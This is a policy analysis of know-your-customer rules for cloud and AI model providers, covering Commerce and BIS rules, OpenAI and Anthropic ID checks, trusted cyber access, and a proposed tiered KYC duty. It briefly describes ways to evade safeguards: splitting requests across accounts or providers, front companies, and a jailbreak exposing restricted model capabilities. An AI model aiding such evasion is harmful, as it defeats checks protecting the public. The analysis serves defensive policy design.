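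The revocation therefore removed most of what made this an AI rule, along with the reseller layer that the Nairobi start-up dealt with. Commerce could try to recover some of the reseller duty from Executive Order 13984, which mentions customers who sub-lease, but that order does not cover reporting of AI training. A new executive order under the same emergency statute could restore both duties.

### Objections and replies

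Commerce asked for views in September 2021, before drafting the rule, and received 21 comments. Some commenters thought the idea would fail because skilled attackers know how to get past identity checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security has no direct answer to this objection. Its proposed rule would require companies to update their programs every year as threats change, which may catch more careless attackers but doesn't solve the problem of convincing front companies.

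Others worried about cost, which Commerce estimated at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. Companies were collecting different information at the time, although they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. In reply, Commerce let each company design its own procedures and let American resellers adopt their supplier's program. It refused to exempt small firms as a group because an attacker can use a small provider as easily as a big one. That is a fair point, but it leaves the firms least able to pay for compliance without general relief.

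Some commenters wanted exemptions for companies with good security, while others thought any exemption would defeat the rule's purpose. Commerce proposed the abuse-prevention program as a compromise. Some commenters also warned that special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies, a concern that the duty to weigh competitiveness partly addresses.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, raised a more serious legal objection to the 2024 text in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. It argued that the training reports would make cloud companies give the government customer details that the Stored Communications Act forbids them to disclose without a subpoena or other legal process. The group asked Commerce to drop the reports, limit them to companies outside the Act, or explain how they are compatible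 with the Act. Commerce never replied in a final rule.

CDT also objected that Americans would have to prove their status, and that keeping so much data on foreigners might break European privacy law. Commerce had addressed the European point only in general terms when it responded to the 2021 comments, claiming that the data was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. That offers little reassurance to a company facing a European regulator. The objection about training reports matters less now that Executive Order 14110 has been revoked, but it would matter again if a new rule made model providers report on their customers.

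### Egan and Heim's threshold

Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023, the same month as Executive Order 14110. They wanted the government to require compute providers, the companies that rent out AI chips, to run KYC checks on customers who use enough computing power to develop a frontier model. Customers below that threshold would be exempt. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

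The threshold makes their scheme far narrower than Commerce's identity checks, which apply even to a foreigner on a free trial, and much closer to the training reports. At the rate assumed above, reaching 10²⁶ calculations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 20,000 H100s running for almost five months. Very few customers order that much computing, and a provider can recognise those orders from its billing records.

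A customer could evade a threshold by splitting its order among several providers, much as money launderers split deposits to stay under a reporting limit. But training a large model across separate companies' data centres is difficult, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. A more lasting problem is that better training methods produce the same ability with fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold misses more models of that ability each year. Egan and Heim propose to keep adjusting the threshold, which requires officials who can tell when it is out of date.

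### Whether a model API is IaaS

If the start-up bought access to Claude or GPT rather than chips, the proposed rule would probably not apply. An API customer sends prompts to predefined software, chosen by the provider. The Senate's Remote Access Security Act leaves out model APIs for the same reason.

The rule could also be read to cover model APIs. Commerce called its definition "expansive" and wrote in the preamble that it covers all services in which a customer contracts for access to hardware that somebody else manages. Proxy services and domain-name lookup count too, although their customers can't run much software of their own. Read literally, the preamble's description would include model APIs, but also webmail and nearly everything else online. Some commenters had asked Commerce not to cover software sold as a service. The regulation requires that customers be able to run software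 that isn't predefined, and a court would give this requirement more weight than a loose sentence in the preamble.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell tools that let a model run code in a temporary environment on the company's servers. If customers can upload and run their own programs there, that part of the service closely resembles IaaS. So does a service that hosts a model whose weights the customer supplies.

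A cloud provider might also identify a model provider's customers incidentally, through its checks on customers who rent servers. If a foreign hospital rents Amazon's servers and buys Claude through the same account, Amazon would already know from the server checks who is behind the Claude requests. A hospital that buys directly from Anthropic wouldn't face those checks. To cover both kinds of purchase, Commerce would need a new definition and a legal basis beyond Executive Order 13984, which is limited to IaaS.

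### Chip-hours and prompts

Chip-hours are a reasonable measure of the danger in training a large model, because a small customer can't train one, but the volume of text is a poor measure of the danger in using one. A publisher translating its whole catalogue may send an API billions of harmless words, while someone who wants working code for a specific break-in may need only a few pages. The provider can count words as precisely as a cloud company counts chip-hours, but a threshold based on that count would flag the publisher rather than the attacker.

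Usage volume can help providers detect distillation, which takes many answers, and attacks in which a model works for hours by itself. A sudden jump in usage is worth investigating. But for many of the worst requests, the provider has to judge what the customer is asking and what the model can do.

The part of the proposed rule based on Executive Order 13984 addresses hackers who rent servers. An attacker may need only one cheap server, so Commerce proposed to have cloud providers identify every foreign customer, however small. A duty for model APIs would face the same difficulty, which makes this part of the rule a better precedent than the training reports or Egan and Heim's threshold. It is also more intrusive, since it reaches people who are doing nothing unusual.

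A large training run lasts for months, so someone can still act on a report filed within 15 days. But a model responds to a request in seconds, so a report two weeks later might help an investigator, but only a check made before the response could have prevented the harm.

Splitting a task is also easier with an API. Somebody can divide it into innocent-looking questions and send them from different accounts, or to different companies, without needing fast connections between those accounts or companies. Verified identities would help a provider link the accounts on its own service, but wouldn't let it see what the same person asked a competitor.

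The exemption for abuse prevention carries over to model providers better than any other part of the rule, since they can already screen requests for warning signs. The drawback is that this screening requires them to process what customers write, whereas a cloud company can learn a lot from traffic patterns and billing.

### Customer checks in the January 2026 chip rule

While the 2024 proposal sat unfinished, BIS began to obtain customer checks by attaching them to chip sales. Its rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case approval of exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse them. To get this treatment, the American exporter must submit several things about remote use:

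- confirmation that military and intelligence users and blacklisted parties won't get remote access to the chips
- a description of the Chinese recipient's KYC procedures for keeping them out
- a list of intended customers who will rent the chips remotely and who are in, or have a parent company based in, China or any of seven other places, including Russia and Iran

If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the recipient won't directly or indirectly give a barred party "remote access to any algorithm trained on" the chips. The recipient can't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees.

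The clause about algorithms seems to cover model APIs. A Chinese cloud company that trains a model on H200s and sells access to it over the internet would have to keep the Chinese military from becoming a customer. BIS thus regulated API access through the sale of the chips, although its 2024 proposal would not have covered it.

This requirement would be hard to enforce. The preamble calls for "rigorous" procedures, but the rule doesn't specify which documents the recipient must check or how it should establish who owns a customer. The Chinese recipient gives the information to an American exporter that wants to make the sale. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but it would have trouble inspecting a Chinese company's customer files. The list of remote users also covers only intended customers, and a cloud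 company's customers change all the time.

Under the November 2026 rule on rented chips, a supplier whose chip sale needs no licence must still tell the buyer that serving restricted companies above the computing limit will require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Checking direct customers may not be enough because the rule can reach services sold through intermediaries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A data centre's existing contracts may not entitle it to ask who its customers' customers are. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

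Neither chip rule covers computers that stay in the United States, where data centre operators still have no general federal duty to verify their customers' identities. The 2024 proposal would have required them to verify the identities of foreign customers.

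## How model providers verify customers today

OpenAI and Anthropic verify some of their customers, although no general American law requires it. They set their own rules, and a customer may not know that a check applies until the company asks for a passport.

### Age, identity, organisation and nationality

Several of these checks use a photo ID, so they can look much the same to the customer, but they answer different questions.

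An age check establishes whether a user is old enough. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, OpenAI began estimating in January 2026 whether ChatGPT users were minors. It considers how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. ChatGPT then filters what a suspected minor sees until the user proves their age with a selfie, an official ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI can also deactivate an account because of the user's age. According to OpenAI's *What happens after I submit my ID for age verification?*, the check usually takes a few hours, and some users complete it through the payments company Stripe. Anthropic also treats age separately, in *Age assurance on Claude*.

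A provider that wants to know its business customers needs both an identity check and an organisation check. The first establishes which person is behind an account, and the second establishes that a company or public body exists and that the applicant may act for it. An impostor could enter the Portuguese hospital's real tax number, and a real employee with a valid passport might have no authority to sign for the hospital.

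Nationality checks on people and ownership checks on companies establish which country a customer is tied to. The results can differ, as when a Lisbon firm with an entirely Portuguese staff has a Chinese parent. An ordinary identity check often doesn't establish either nationality or ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship, so even if Anthropic had verified every customer, it wouldn't have known from those checks whom the June 2026 order covered.

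### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI introduced an ID check for API customers, called Verified Organization, in April 2025. Singh (2025) reported that the company's stated aim was to reduce unsafe use of its models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that OpenAI had recently announced it had removed accounts belonging to users in China and North Korea. To verify, a customer needed a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that some organisations wouldn't qualify.

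Despite its name, the first version of OpenAI's organization verification mainly checked the identity of the person holding the ID. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the version in force in November 2026, which has separate business and identity checks. OpenAI may require either or both.

For the business check, the hospital would give its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, give its address, and describe what it does or how it plans to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the applicant is authorised to complete the process. It may compare the answers with business registers or tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening", which it doesn't explain.

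For OpenAI's identity check, an employee of the customer photographs an original, physical ID and may have to take a selfie. Passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and work-authorisation cards all qualify if they are valid and have a photo. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital IDs, including mobile driving licences. The ID must come from a supported country or territory, which excludes China. A Chinese engineer in Berlin therefore couldn't use her passport, although her German residence permit might be enough.

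By August 2026, OpenAI had replaced the 90-day rule, which Wallstreetcn still reported in June, with a stricter one. A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who attempts more may lose access. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new company name with the same passport, but it also creates trouble for honest customers. A freelancer could previously verify about four clients a year and can now verify at most one. If the hospital's IT manager has already verified her own account, the rule as written requires a colleague to verify the hospital's.

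### Which OpenAI models require verification

OpenAI's early verification requirements covered some specific features. A thread on its developer forum, *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, quotes the help page of April 2025. Verification let customers stream answers from o3, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, and see summaries of the reasoning of o3 and three related models. Streaming means receiving the text as the model generates it. Later that year, users in another forum thread reported that anyone could call GPT-5 but only verified organisations could stream it.

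Those users couldn't see why streaming should be riskier, and one called the arrangement senseless. A plausible reason is that a streamed answer starts to reach the customer before OpenAI can check all of it. It is more obvious why OpenAI would protect reasoning summaries, which are useful for distillation.

Customers could not use other models at all without ID verification, even if they had a long record of paying their bills. In *Gpt-images-1 403;What are the conditions for requesting this model gpt-image-1?*, a customer on the highest usage tier got an error message requiring the organisation to be verified before it could use OpenAI's image model.

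OpenAI's current help page refers only to "certain products, features, models, or programs" without listing the models. A customer therefore can't tell from it whether GPT-6.2, the newest model in OpenAI's *Changelog* in November 2026, requires verification. Passing verification doesn't guarantee access, since some models need a separate approval, and approval for one product doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

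A customer who fails verification keeps whatever access it already had, so the penalty is mild for someone using an older model but serious for a company that has built its product around a newer one. OpenAI's staff can't override a result, and the company won't give details about a particular decision. Some customers can retry or appeal, and the notice they receive should indicate whether they can. Under an earlier version of the system, a developer, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID, and a reply on the forum explained that there was no way to try again.

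OpenAI can also ask any user for identification on vaguer grounds. According to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, it occasionally does this to confirm that someone is eligible to use its services, and it makes no exceptions.

### Anthropic's photo-ID and selfie checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a photo ID in April 2026. Users photograph a physical document and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic estimates that this typically takes less than five minutes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't accept scans or digital IDs.

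Anthropic's procedure at first covered only individuals. By the end of August, *Identity verification on Claude* included a version for businesses, in which applicants supply the organisation's legal name, address and registration number as well as a personal ID.

Anthropic has given two accounts of what triggers a check, and they don't quite match. Its help page lists access to "certain capabilities", routine "platform integrity checks", and other safety and compliance measures. The News International's *Claude now wants your passport* noted in April that Anthropic hadn't said which capabilities, and the help page still didn't in August. In June, after the checks attracted wider attention, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar described them as part of the appeals process for a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. An Anthropic spokesperson wouldn't tell TechCrunch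 (2026) how many users that was.

If Shihipar's account is complete, the check gives suspicious accounts a second chance, and ordinary customers will never see it. The help page's wording allows much broader checks, such as requiring ID for a particular model. Anthropic kept that wording after he spoke, so customers should probably base their plans on the help page.

Persona, an identity-verification company, carries out the checks. It collects and holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona may keep them and how it may use them. Anthropic's staff can look at the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy or store the images itself or train models on them.

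Anthropic promises on its help page to share verification data with outsiders only when valid legal process requires it. Its general privacy policy is looser and allows disclosure of personal data to the authorities if Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with illegal activity or enforce its terms. A user could reasonably rely on the promise because it is more specific, but Anthropic hasn't explained which text prevails.

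Users get several attempts at Anthropic's identity check and can then ask for help through a form. Anthropic doesn't say what happens to the account if the user still can't pass. Banned users can appeal through a separate form, and passing the identity check doesn't protect an account that has broken Anthropic's rules.

### Did Anthropic start collecting nationality data?

HSF Kramer presumed that Anthropic had added citizenship and nationality data to its privacy policy to comply with the June 2026 order. The policy's text only partly supports this.

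ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared Anthropic's old and new policies line by line. Anthropic published the new one on 8 June, four days before the order arrived, and it took effect on 8 July. A new clause on "Verification Data" covers an image of the user's ID and the information on it, a photo or video of the user, and a facial geometry template (a set of measurements of the face). The clause gives ID numbers and dates of birth as examples and doesn't mention nationality. ConductAtlas (2026) logged another change on 9 July, but it only moved an introductory sentence.

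Anthropic can still learn a user's nationality under this clause, because a passport shows it. HSF Kramer may have read the clause that way, or may have had other wording in mind. But Anthropic wrote the clause before it knew about the order, so the clause can't have been a response to the order.

It also wouldn't help much if the government issued a similar order tomorrow. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July changes apply only to consumer accounts (Free, Pro and Max), not to the Team and Enterprise plans or the developer platform, where customers buy API access. The changes wouldn't affect the hospital's contract, and Anthropic would still need another way to find out the nationality of the hospital's doctors.

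### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic has long refused service in certain regions, including China, but a Chinese company could get around this by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic adopted a rule barring organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of one of these regions, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in these regions.

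Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore software firm. The firm can't buy Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. If the Chinese company owned 45%, the firm would pass the numerical test, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the Chinese company controlled it another way, perhaps through special voting rights. A Chinese citizen who works for a Portuguese-owned hospital isn't affected, because the rule concerns who owns the company.

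Anthropic gave two main reasons. Companies under such control may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services at home, and they could use Claude's answers to develop competing models. The first reason applies wherever the firm is located, since a parent company can pass on what its subsidiary learns.

The rule is much clearer than the evidence Anthropic uses to enforce it. Its business check asks for a name, an address and a registration number, but not a list of shareholders. Anthropic can use the number to look up the company in a register. Some registers show who owns a company, but others show little or name only another holding company. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far up the chain of ownership it looks or how many customers it has turned away. OpenAI's "risk screening" may also cover ownership, though its verification page doesn't set an ownership limit.

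### Google and Amazon

Google relied on lighter checks. Under its 2025 terms for the Gemini API, developers had to be at least 18 and in a supported country or territory. They needed a Google account and, for paid use, a billing account. Google didn't generally require a photo ID, but it could ask for documents if it had doubts about a payment account. A company setting up an organisation on Google Cloud also had to prove that it controlled its internet domain. For the hospital, this is decent evidence that the request comes from whoever runs its website, without requiring anyone's passport, but a front company can register its own domain in minutes.

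To get Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service in late 2025, first-time customers had to fill in a form with their company's name, website, industry, intended users and purpose. Amazon's ordinary account and billing checks also applied. Amazon granted access as soon as the customer submitted the form, so nobody could have investigated the answers first. The form might still be useful later if a customer's use of Claude differs greatly from what it declared.

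### Trusted access for security work

Customers who pass ordinary verification can use models that the provider is willing to sell fairly widely. Before granting trusted access, the provider also has to consider what the applicant will do with capabilities it withholds from everyone else.

OpenAI's main programme for individual defenders is Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, applicants go through a government ID check, further KYC checks, and an assessment of other signals, such as whether their device appears secure. Persona handles the verification, and OpenAI decides how much cyber capability each person or organisation gets. If the hospital's security engineer wants to test whether a known vulnerability would let an attacker into the network, the model might refuse part of that work on a standard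 account because an attacker would make the same request, but trusted access may allow it.

A passport can show who the engineer is, but not that she is authorised to attack this particular network. OpenAI says it is looking for people doing legitimate cybersecurity work. Applicants would benefit from knowing how much weight it gives to an employer's confirmation, a professional record or earlier use of its models. A criminal with a clean record and a real passport could presumably pass the identity check, so a lot depends on how OpenAI judges whether the work is legitimate, which outsiders can't examine.

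Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a physical device such as a small USB key. Members who don't set one up go back to standard access. The ID check connects a real person to the account when she applies, and the passkey makes it much harder for a thief to use the account afterwards. The passkey doesn't stop her from handing her laptop to someone else. Software that uses an API key never logs in, so the address allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber provides similar protection in that case.

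Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with organisations rather than individuals. HSF Kramer describes the first participants as a few dozen trusted cybersecurity vendors and major technology companies, along with the US government. They got access to Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release and which reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. The benefit is potentially large, because software companies can find and repair such flaws before attackers learn of them.

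Anthropic chose the partners, presumably favouring companies whose software runs on millions of computers because they can protect many people by fixing it. But "trusted" isn't a criterion an applicant can set out to meet, and Anthropic might never notice a small firm that maintains an obscure but vital program. For a few days in June, the Commerce Department decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, using its own list.

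### The first release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. HSF Kramer cites reports that the limit was to last while officials evaluated security concerns.

It isn't clear who approved the partners. Semafor called them government-approved, which suggests that officials could reject a name. If OpenAI drew up the list and officials only received it, the company did the vetting and the government mainly gained information. An organisation left off the list needs to know which of the two to ask. Neither OpenAI nor the government published selection criteria.

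Partners could use a new model early, and a lead of a few weeks can be valuable in a competitive market. Unlike members of Trusted Access for Cyber, they weren't necessarily getting a more permissive version than the public would eventually have. The restriction gave officials time to examine the model before millions of people could use it. Customers who didn't get early access had done nothing wrong, but they had to wait for the public release.

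### What a refusal means, provider by provider

The companies' help pages don't give how many customers they check, what share fail, or what share of those failures are mistakes. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a check mostly stops impostors or people with blurry photos. Anthropic's page also gives no retention period for the images that Persona holds. The table marks the other main gaps as "not disclosed". Its Google and Amazon rows describe the companies' practice in 2025.

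| Provider and check | What triggers it | Evidence required | Who holds the data | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, organisation verification | Use of certain products, features or models; full list not disclosed | Business details and documents, a physical photo ID and possibly a selfie, or both | Not disclosed on the help page | Existing access continues; retries and appeals only in some cases |
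| OpenAI, age check | An estimate that the user is a minor, or a deactivated account | Selfie, photo ID or both | Stripe handles some checks | Filtered content, or the account stays closed |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | An application for more cyber capability | Government ID, KYC checks and device signals; a passkey for individuals | Persona handles the checks | Standard access |
| OpenAI, first release of GPT-5.6 | Early access to the model | Not disclosed | OpenAI; the government also had the partners' names | A wait for the wider release |
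| Anthropic, identity and business verification | Certain capabilities, integrity checks or a flagged account; details not disclosed | Physical photo ID and possibly a selfie; also a registration number for organisations | Persona, with access for Anthropic | More attempts, then a help form; final outcome not disclosed |
| Anthropic, ownership rule | Control from an unsupported region | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No service |
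| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Selection by Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No access to Mythos |
| Google, Gemini API | Sign-up and billing | Google account and payment details | Google | No API access, or no paid use |
| Amazon, Claude on Bedrock | First use of an Anthropic model | A form about the company and its purpose | Amazon | No access to Claude through Bedrock |

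## What a know-your-customer duty for model providers would require

OpenAI and Anthropic can change or drop their customer checks at will, because no general American law requires them. With one possible exception, none of the bills reviewed would impose a KYC duty on model providers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals for safety audits, incident reports, emergency orders and a ban on superintelligence, but no duty to identify a model's customers. The possible exception is an August 2026 bill on deterring distillation, which appears in Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), since it's hard to stop distillation without knowing who is behind an account.

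Congress has considered identity checks for other purposes. A bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) would require procedures to verify advertisers, and the GUARD Act would make chatbot companies verify their users' ages. According to International Business Times UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*, a tick-box or a typed date of birth wouldn't be enough. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* say companies would have to check every user. The GUARD Act would do little for security, because an adult hacker would pass an age check.

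Financial regulation offers a better template. In June 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed a customer identification rule for issuers of payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a stable value, usually against a currency. Comments closed on 21 August. The proposed rule, reproduced in RegAlert's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), covers most of what a duty for model providers would need, but leaves monitoring and most reporting to a separate rule.

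### Scope: models, providers and customers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, has a ready-made definition of a covered model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so a small model built for hacking could fall below the threshold. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, which is the wrong direction if training methods keep improving.

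A capability threshold would track a model's danger more closely than a compute threshold. OpenAI already rates its models' cyber abilities, but a law that relied on companies' own ratings would give them a reason to rate their models low. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, and similar bodies could test models for a KYC duty. A sensible law might use 10²⁶ training calculations as a first filter and let a regulator add smaller models that prove dangerous in tests.

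The bill classifies companies by their revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These thresholds suit duties about training, but they would not cover a company that resells models without training any. A KYC duty should cover anyone who sells access to a covered model.

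The stablecoin regulators considered duties that varied only with an issuer's size, but provisionally rejected them because weak checks at some issuers would give criminals a way in. They proposed that each issuer write a program appropriate to its size and business. The same argument applies against exempting small sellers of model access, since a small host can serve a dangerous model as easily as a large host can.

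Deciding who counts as a customer is harder. Under the stablecoin proposal, a customer is someone with a "formal relationship" with the issuer. A person who buys tokens on an exchange doesn't become the issuer's customer just by holding them. The regulators thought that identifying every user would be nearly impossible and could cripple the industry.

Someone who uses an app built on a model API is in a similar position. But a stablecoin issuer learns very little about the people who trade its tokens, while a model provider receives the app user's prompts. Exempting indirect users would therefore give up more useful information than exempting stablecoin traders does, and the law should at least require the company that runs the app to know who they are.

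A law for model providers should also set a deadline for verifying the identity of existing customers. The stablecoin proposal exempts existing account holders if the issuer reasonably believes it knows who they are, but an API customer may have paid its bills for three years without anyone checking its name. The proposal would give stablecoin issuers 12 months to prepare.

### What to collect from a person and a company

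Before opening an account for an individual, a stablecoin issuer would have to collect a name, date of birth, home address and identification number. Americans would give a taxpayer number, and foreigners could give a number from a passport or similar document. The 2024 cloud proposal would not have required identification numbers. These numbers help distinguish people with the same name, which matters if one of them is on a sanctions list, but they can do a lot of damage if they leak. For ordinary models, a name, contact details, country and payment method are probably enough. The provider could ask for more if the name matches one on a sanctions list or the customer wants a more dangerous capability.

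Companies would give the same four kinds of information, with the date of formation in place of the date of birth. The address has to be physical, so a post office box or virtual office doesn't qualify. This requirement makes sense for catching shell companies, but a software start-up whose staff all work from home might have to give a founder's home address.

A model provider needs more than this from a company:

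- its beneficial owners, its corporate shareholders, and the country of its ultimate parent
- the name of the person applying, with proof that they may act for the company
- what the company will use the model for, and whether it will resell access

The stablecoin proposal doesn't generally require issuers to find out who owns a company. An issuer looks at the people with authority or control over the account only if it can't verify the company any other way. Banks collect ownership information under a separate FinCEN rule, so a drafter who copied only the stablecoin text would leave out the check most likely to expose a front company. Customers can easily invent a purpose, but a provider that asks for one can compare it with how they later use the model.

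### Verification after the end of US ownership filings

Under the stablecoin proposal, an issuer would need a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is, with some freedom in how to form it. The issuer could use documents, such as a passport or certified articles of incorporation, or compare the customer's details with a credit agency's records or a public database. A state-issued mobile driving licence could count, although OpenAI and Anthropic currently reject digital IDs.

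Ownership is much harder to verify, and FinCEN has removed one possible way to do it. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, about 32 million companies had to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. A final rule in force since 14 August 2026 permanently exempts every company formed in the United States, whoever owns it. About 20,000 foreign companies are still covered, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* says those companies report only their non-American owners.

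Congress opened FinCEN's ownership database to banks and government agencies, but not to the public or software companies, so model providers never used it to check customers. Congress can no longer solve the problem simply by giving them access, because a Chinese company can form a subsidiary in Delaware that has no duty to tell FinCEN who owns it. A rule meant to keep models from rivals would need to detect this kind of customer.

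To identify a customer's owners, providers would have to rely on the customer's own share register, state records that usually don't list owners, and commercial databases that often have little information on small private firms. A front company can forge its share register and may not appear in the databases.

Banks must still identify a company's owners when it opens an account. In principle, a model provider could ask the customer's bank to confirm the owners it identified. The stablecoin proposal would allow issuers to rely on federally regulated financial institutions in this way, under a contract that requires yearly certification. But a bank would have little reason to take on the same responsibility for a model provider.

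### Sanctions lists, export lists and the 50 percent rule

Americans generally may not deal with the people and companies on the US Treasury's sanctions lists, even to sell them a service, so model providers already need to screen for them. The stablecoin proposal would also require issuers to check government lists of suspected terrorists. The authorities haven't designated any lists for this purpose, so issuers would wait for a notice rather than search for lists themselves. A law for model providers should likewise have the authorities tell them which lists to check, so that small providers don't have to guess.

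The Entity List, which BIS maintains, names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American items. In its advisory opinions, BIS doesn't treat remote use of hosted software as an export, so a listed company that only sends prompts may not need a licence. If a KYC law requires providers to check the Entity List, it should also specify what they must do when they find a match.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a further rule for companies owned by listed parties, then suspended it that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), BIS hasn't repealed or revised the rule, which will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

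This Affiliates Rule, or 50 percent rule, would extend a listed party's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds stakes together, so a company is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. The rule also covers any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by a covered company. If a listed company owns 60% of firm A, and A owns 50% of firm B, the rule covers B, even though the listed company's indirect share of B is only 30%.

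The ordinary 25% test for beneficial owners would miss many of these cases. Five listed companies could jointly own half of a customer with 10% each, all well below the threshold. A provider would need to ask about every corporate shareholder, or at least have the customer declare that listed parties don't jointly own half of it. Matching names against the government's combined screening list wouldn't be enough, because some subsidiaries of listed companies aren't on it.

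The 50 percent rule has gaps of its own. It doesn't cover American companies, even if listed parties own them, and it doesn't automatically cover a company that a listed party controls with less than half the shares. Its threshold is slightly stricter than Anthropic's "more than 50%", since it would cover a joint venture exactly half owned by listed parties.

A KYC law could require providers to apply whatever ownership rule BIS has in force. Lawmakers wouldn't need to pass a new law each time BIS changes the rule, but providers' duties could change with every trade truce between Washington and Beijing.

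### Risk tiers

A student summarising an article shouldn't need the same checks as someone who wants help breaking into a network. Financial rules already make similar distinctions. Banks must have full identification programs, while money transmitters must verify a person's identity only for certain activities.

Some proposals base customer checks on the capability of the AI system. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls for identity checks, logging and revocable access for the most capable systems. Others base checks on usage volume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's safety framework, which includes KYC screening for "users with high output needs". Usage volume helps a provider spot resale and distillation, but capability is the better guide to hacking and weapons risks.

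The tiers in this table are illustrative, and the spending figure is invented.

| Illustrative tier | Who belongs in it | Checks before access | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Users of widely sold models who spend less than $5,000 a month | Contact details, country, payment method and sanctions screening | Photo ID only if something doesn't add up |
| High-volume | Customers who spend $5,000 a month or more, and all resellers | Company identity, owners, ultimate parent and purpose | Review of sudden growth or a change of owner |
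| Restricted | Users of capabilities withheld from the public | The same company checks, photo ID for each user, and proof that the work is authorised | Logs for each user, and access that expires with the project |

A customer could stay below $5,000 by opening several accounts, so the limit should apply to all accounts with the same owner. The customer could still avoid the limit by splitting the work among providers.

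The Portuguese hospital might easily spend $5,000 a month on discharge letters. As a public body, it could answer the ownership questions in minutes, and no one should treat it as a suspected attacker for spending that much.

Tiers also depend on the provider's safeguards. A broad jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, could have given an ordinary account the capabilities that Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5 users. A law that relied on tiers would need to make providers test these safeguards, and move a model into a stricter tier if the safeguards failed.

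### Monitoring after sign-up

At a minimum, the provider can keep logs that link each request to an account. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this "authenticated account identity and request tracing" and distinguishes it from full KYC. All four vendors it examined offer some version of this. Investigators can use the logs to trace an attack, and the provider doesn't have to judge which customers look dangerous. However, nobody might look at the logs until a victim complains.

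A stronger duty would require providers to look for activity that contradicts what the customer told them. A provider should question a small translation business that suddenly sends a hundred times its usual traffic, or a hospital whose account has new log-ins from a country where it has no staff, and it can detect both without reading any prompts.

Providers can recognize many dangerous requests only by their content. The law could require automated screening for a short list of severe harms and allow a person to read a conversation only after the system flags it. For restricted capabilities, where the customer has agreed to closer supervision, a provider could also compare the requests with the work the customer described. This approach seems better than asking providers to look for anything "suspicious", which would encourage them to read far too much.

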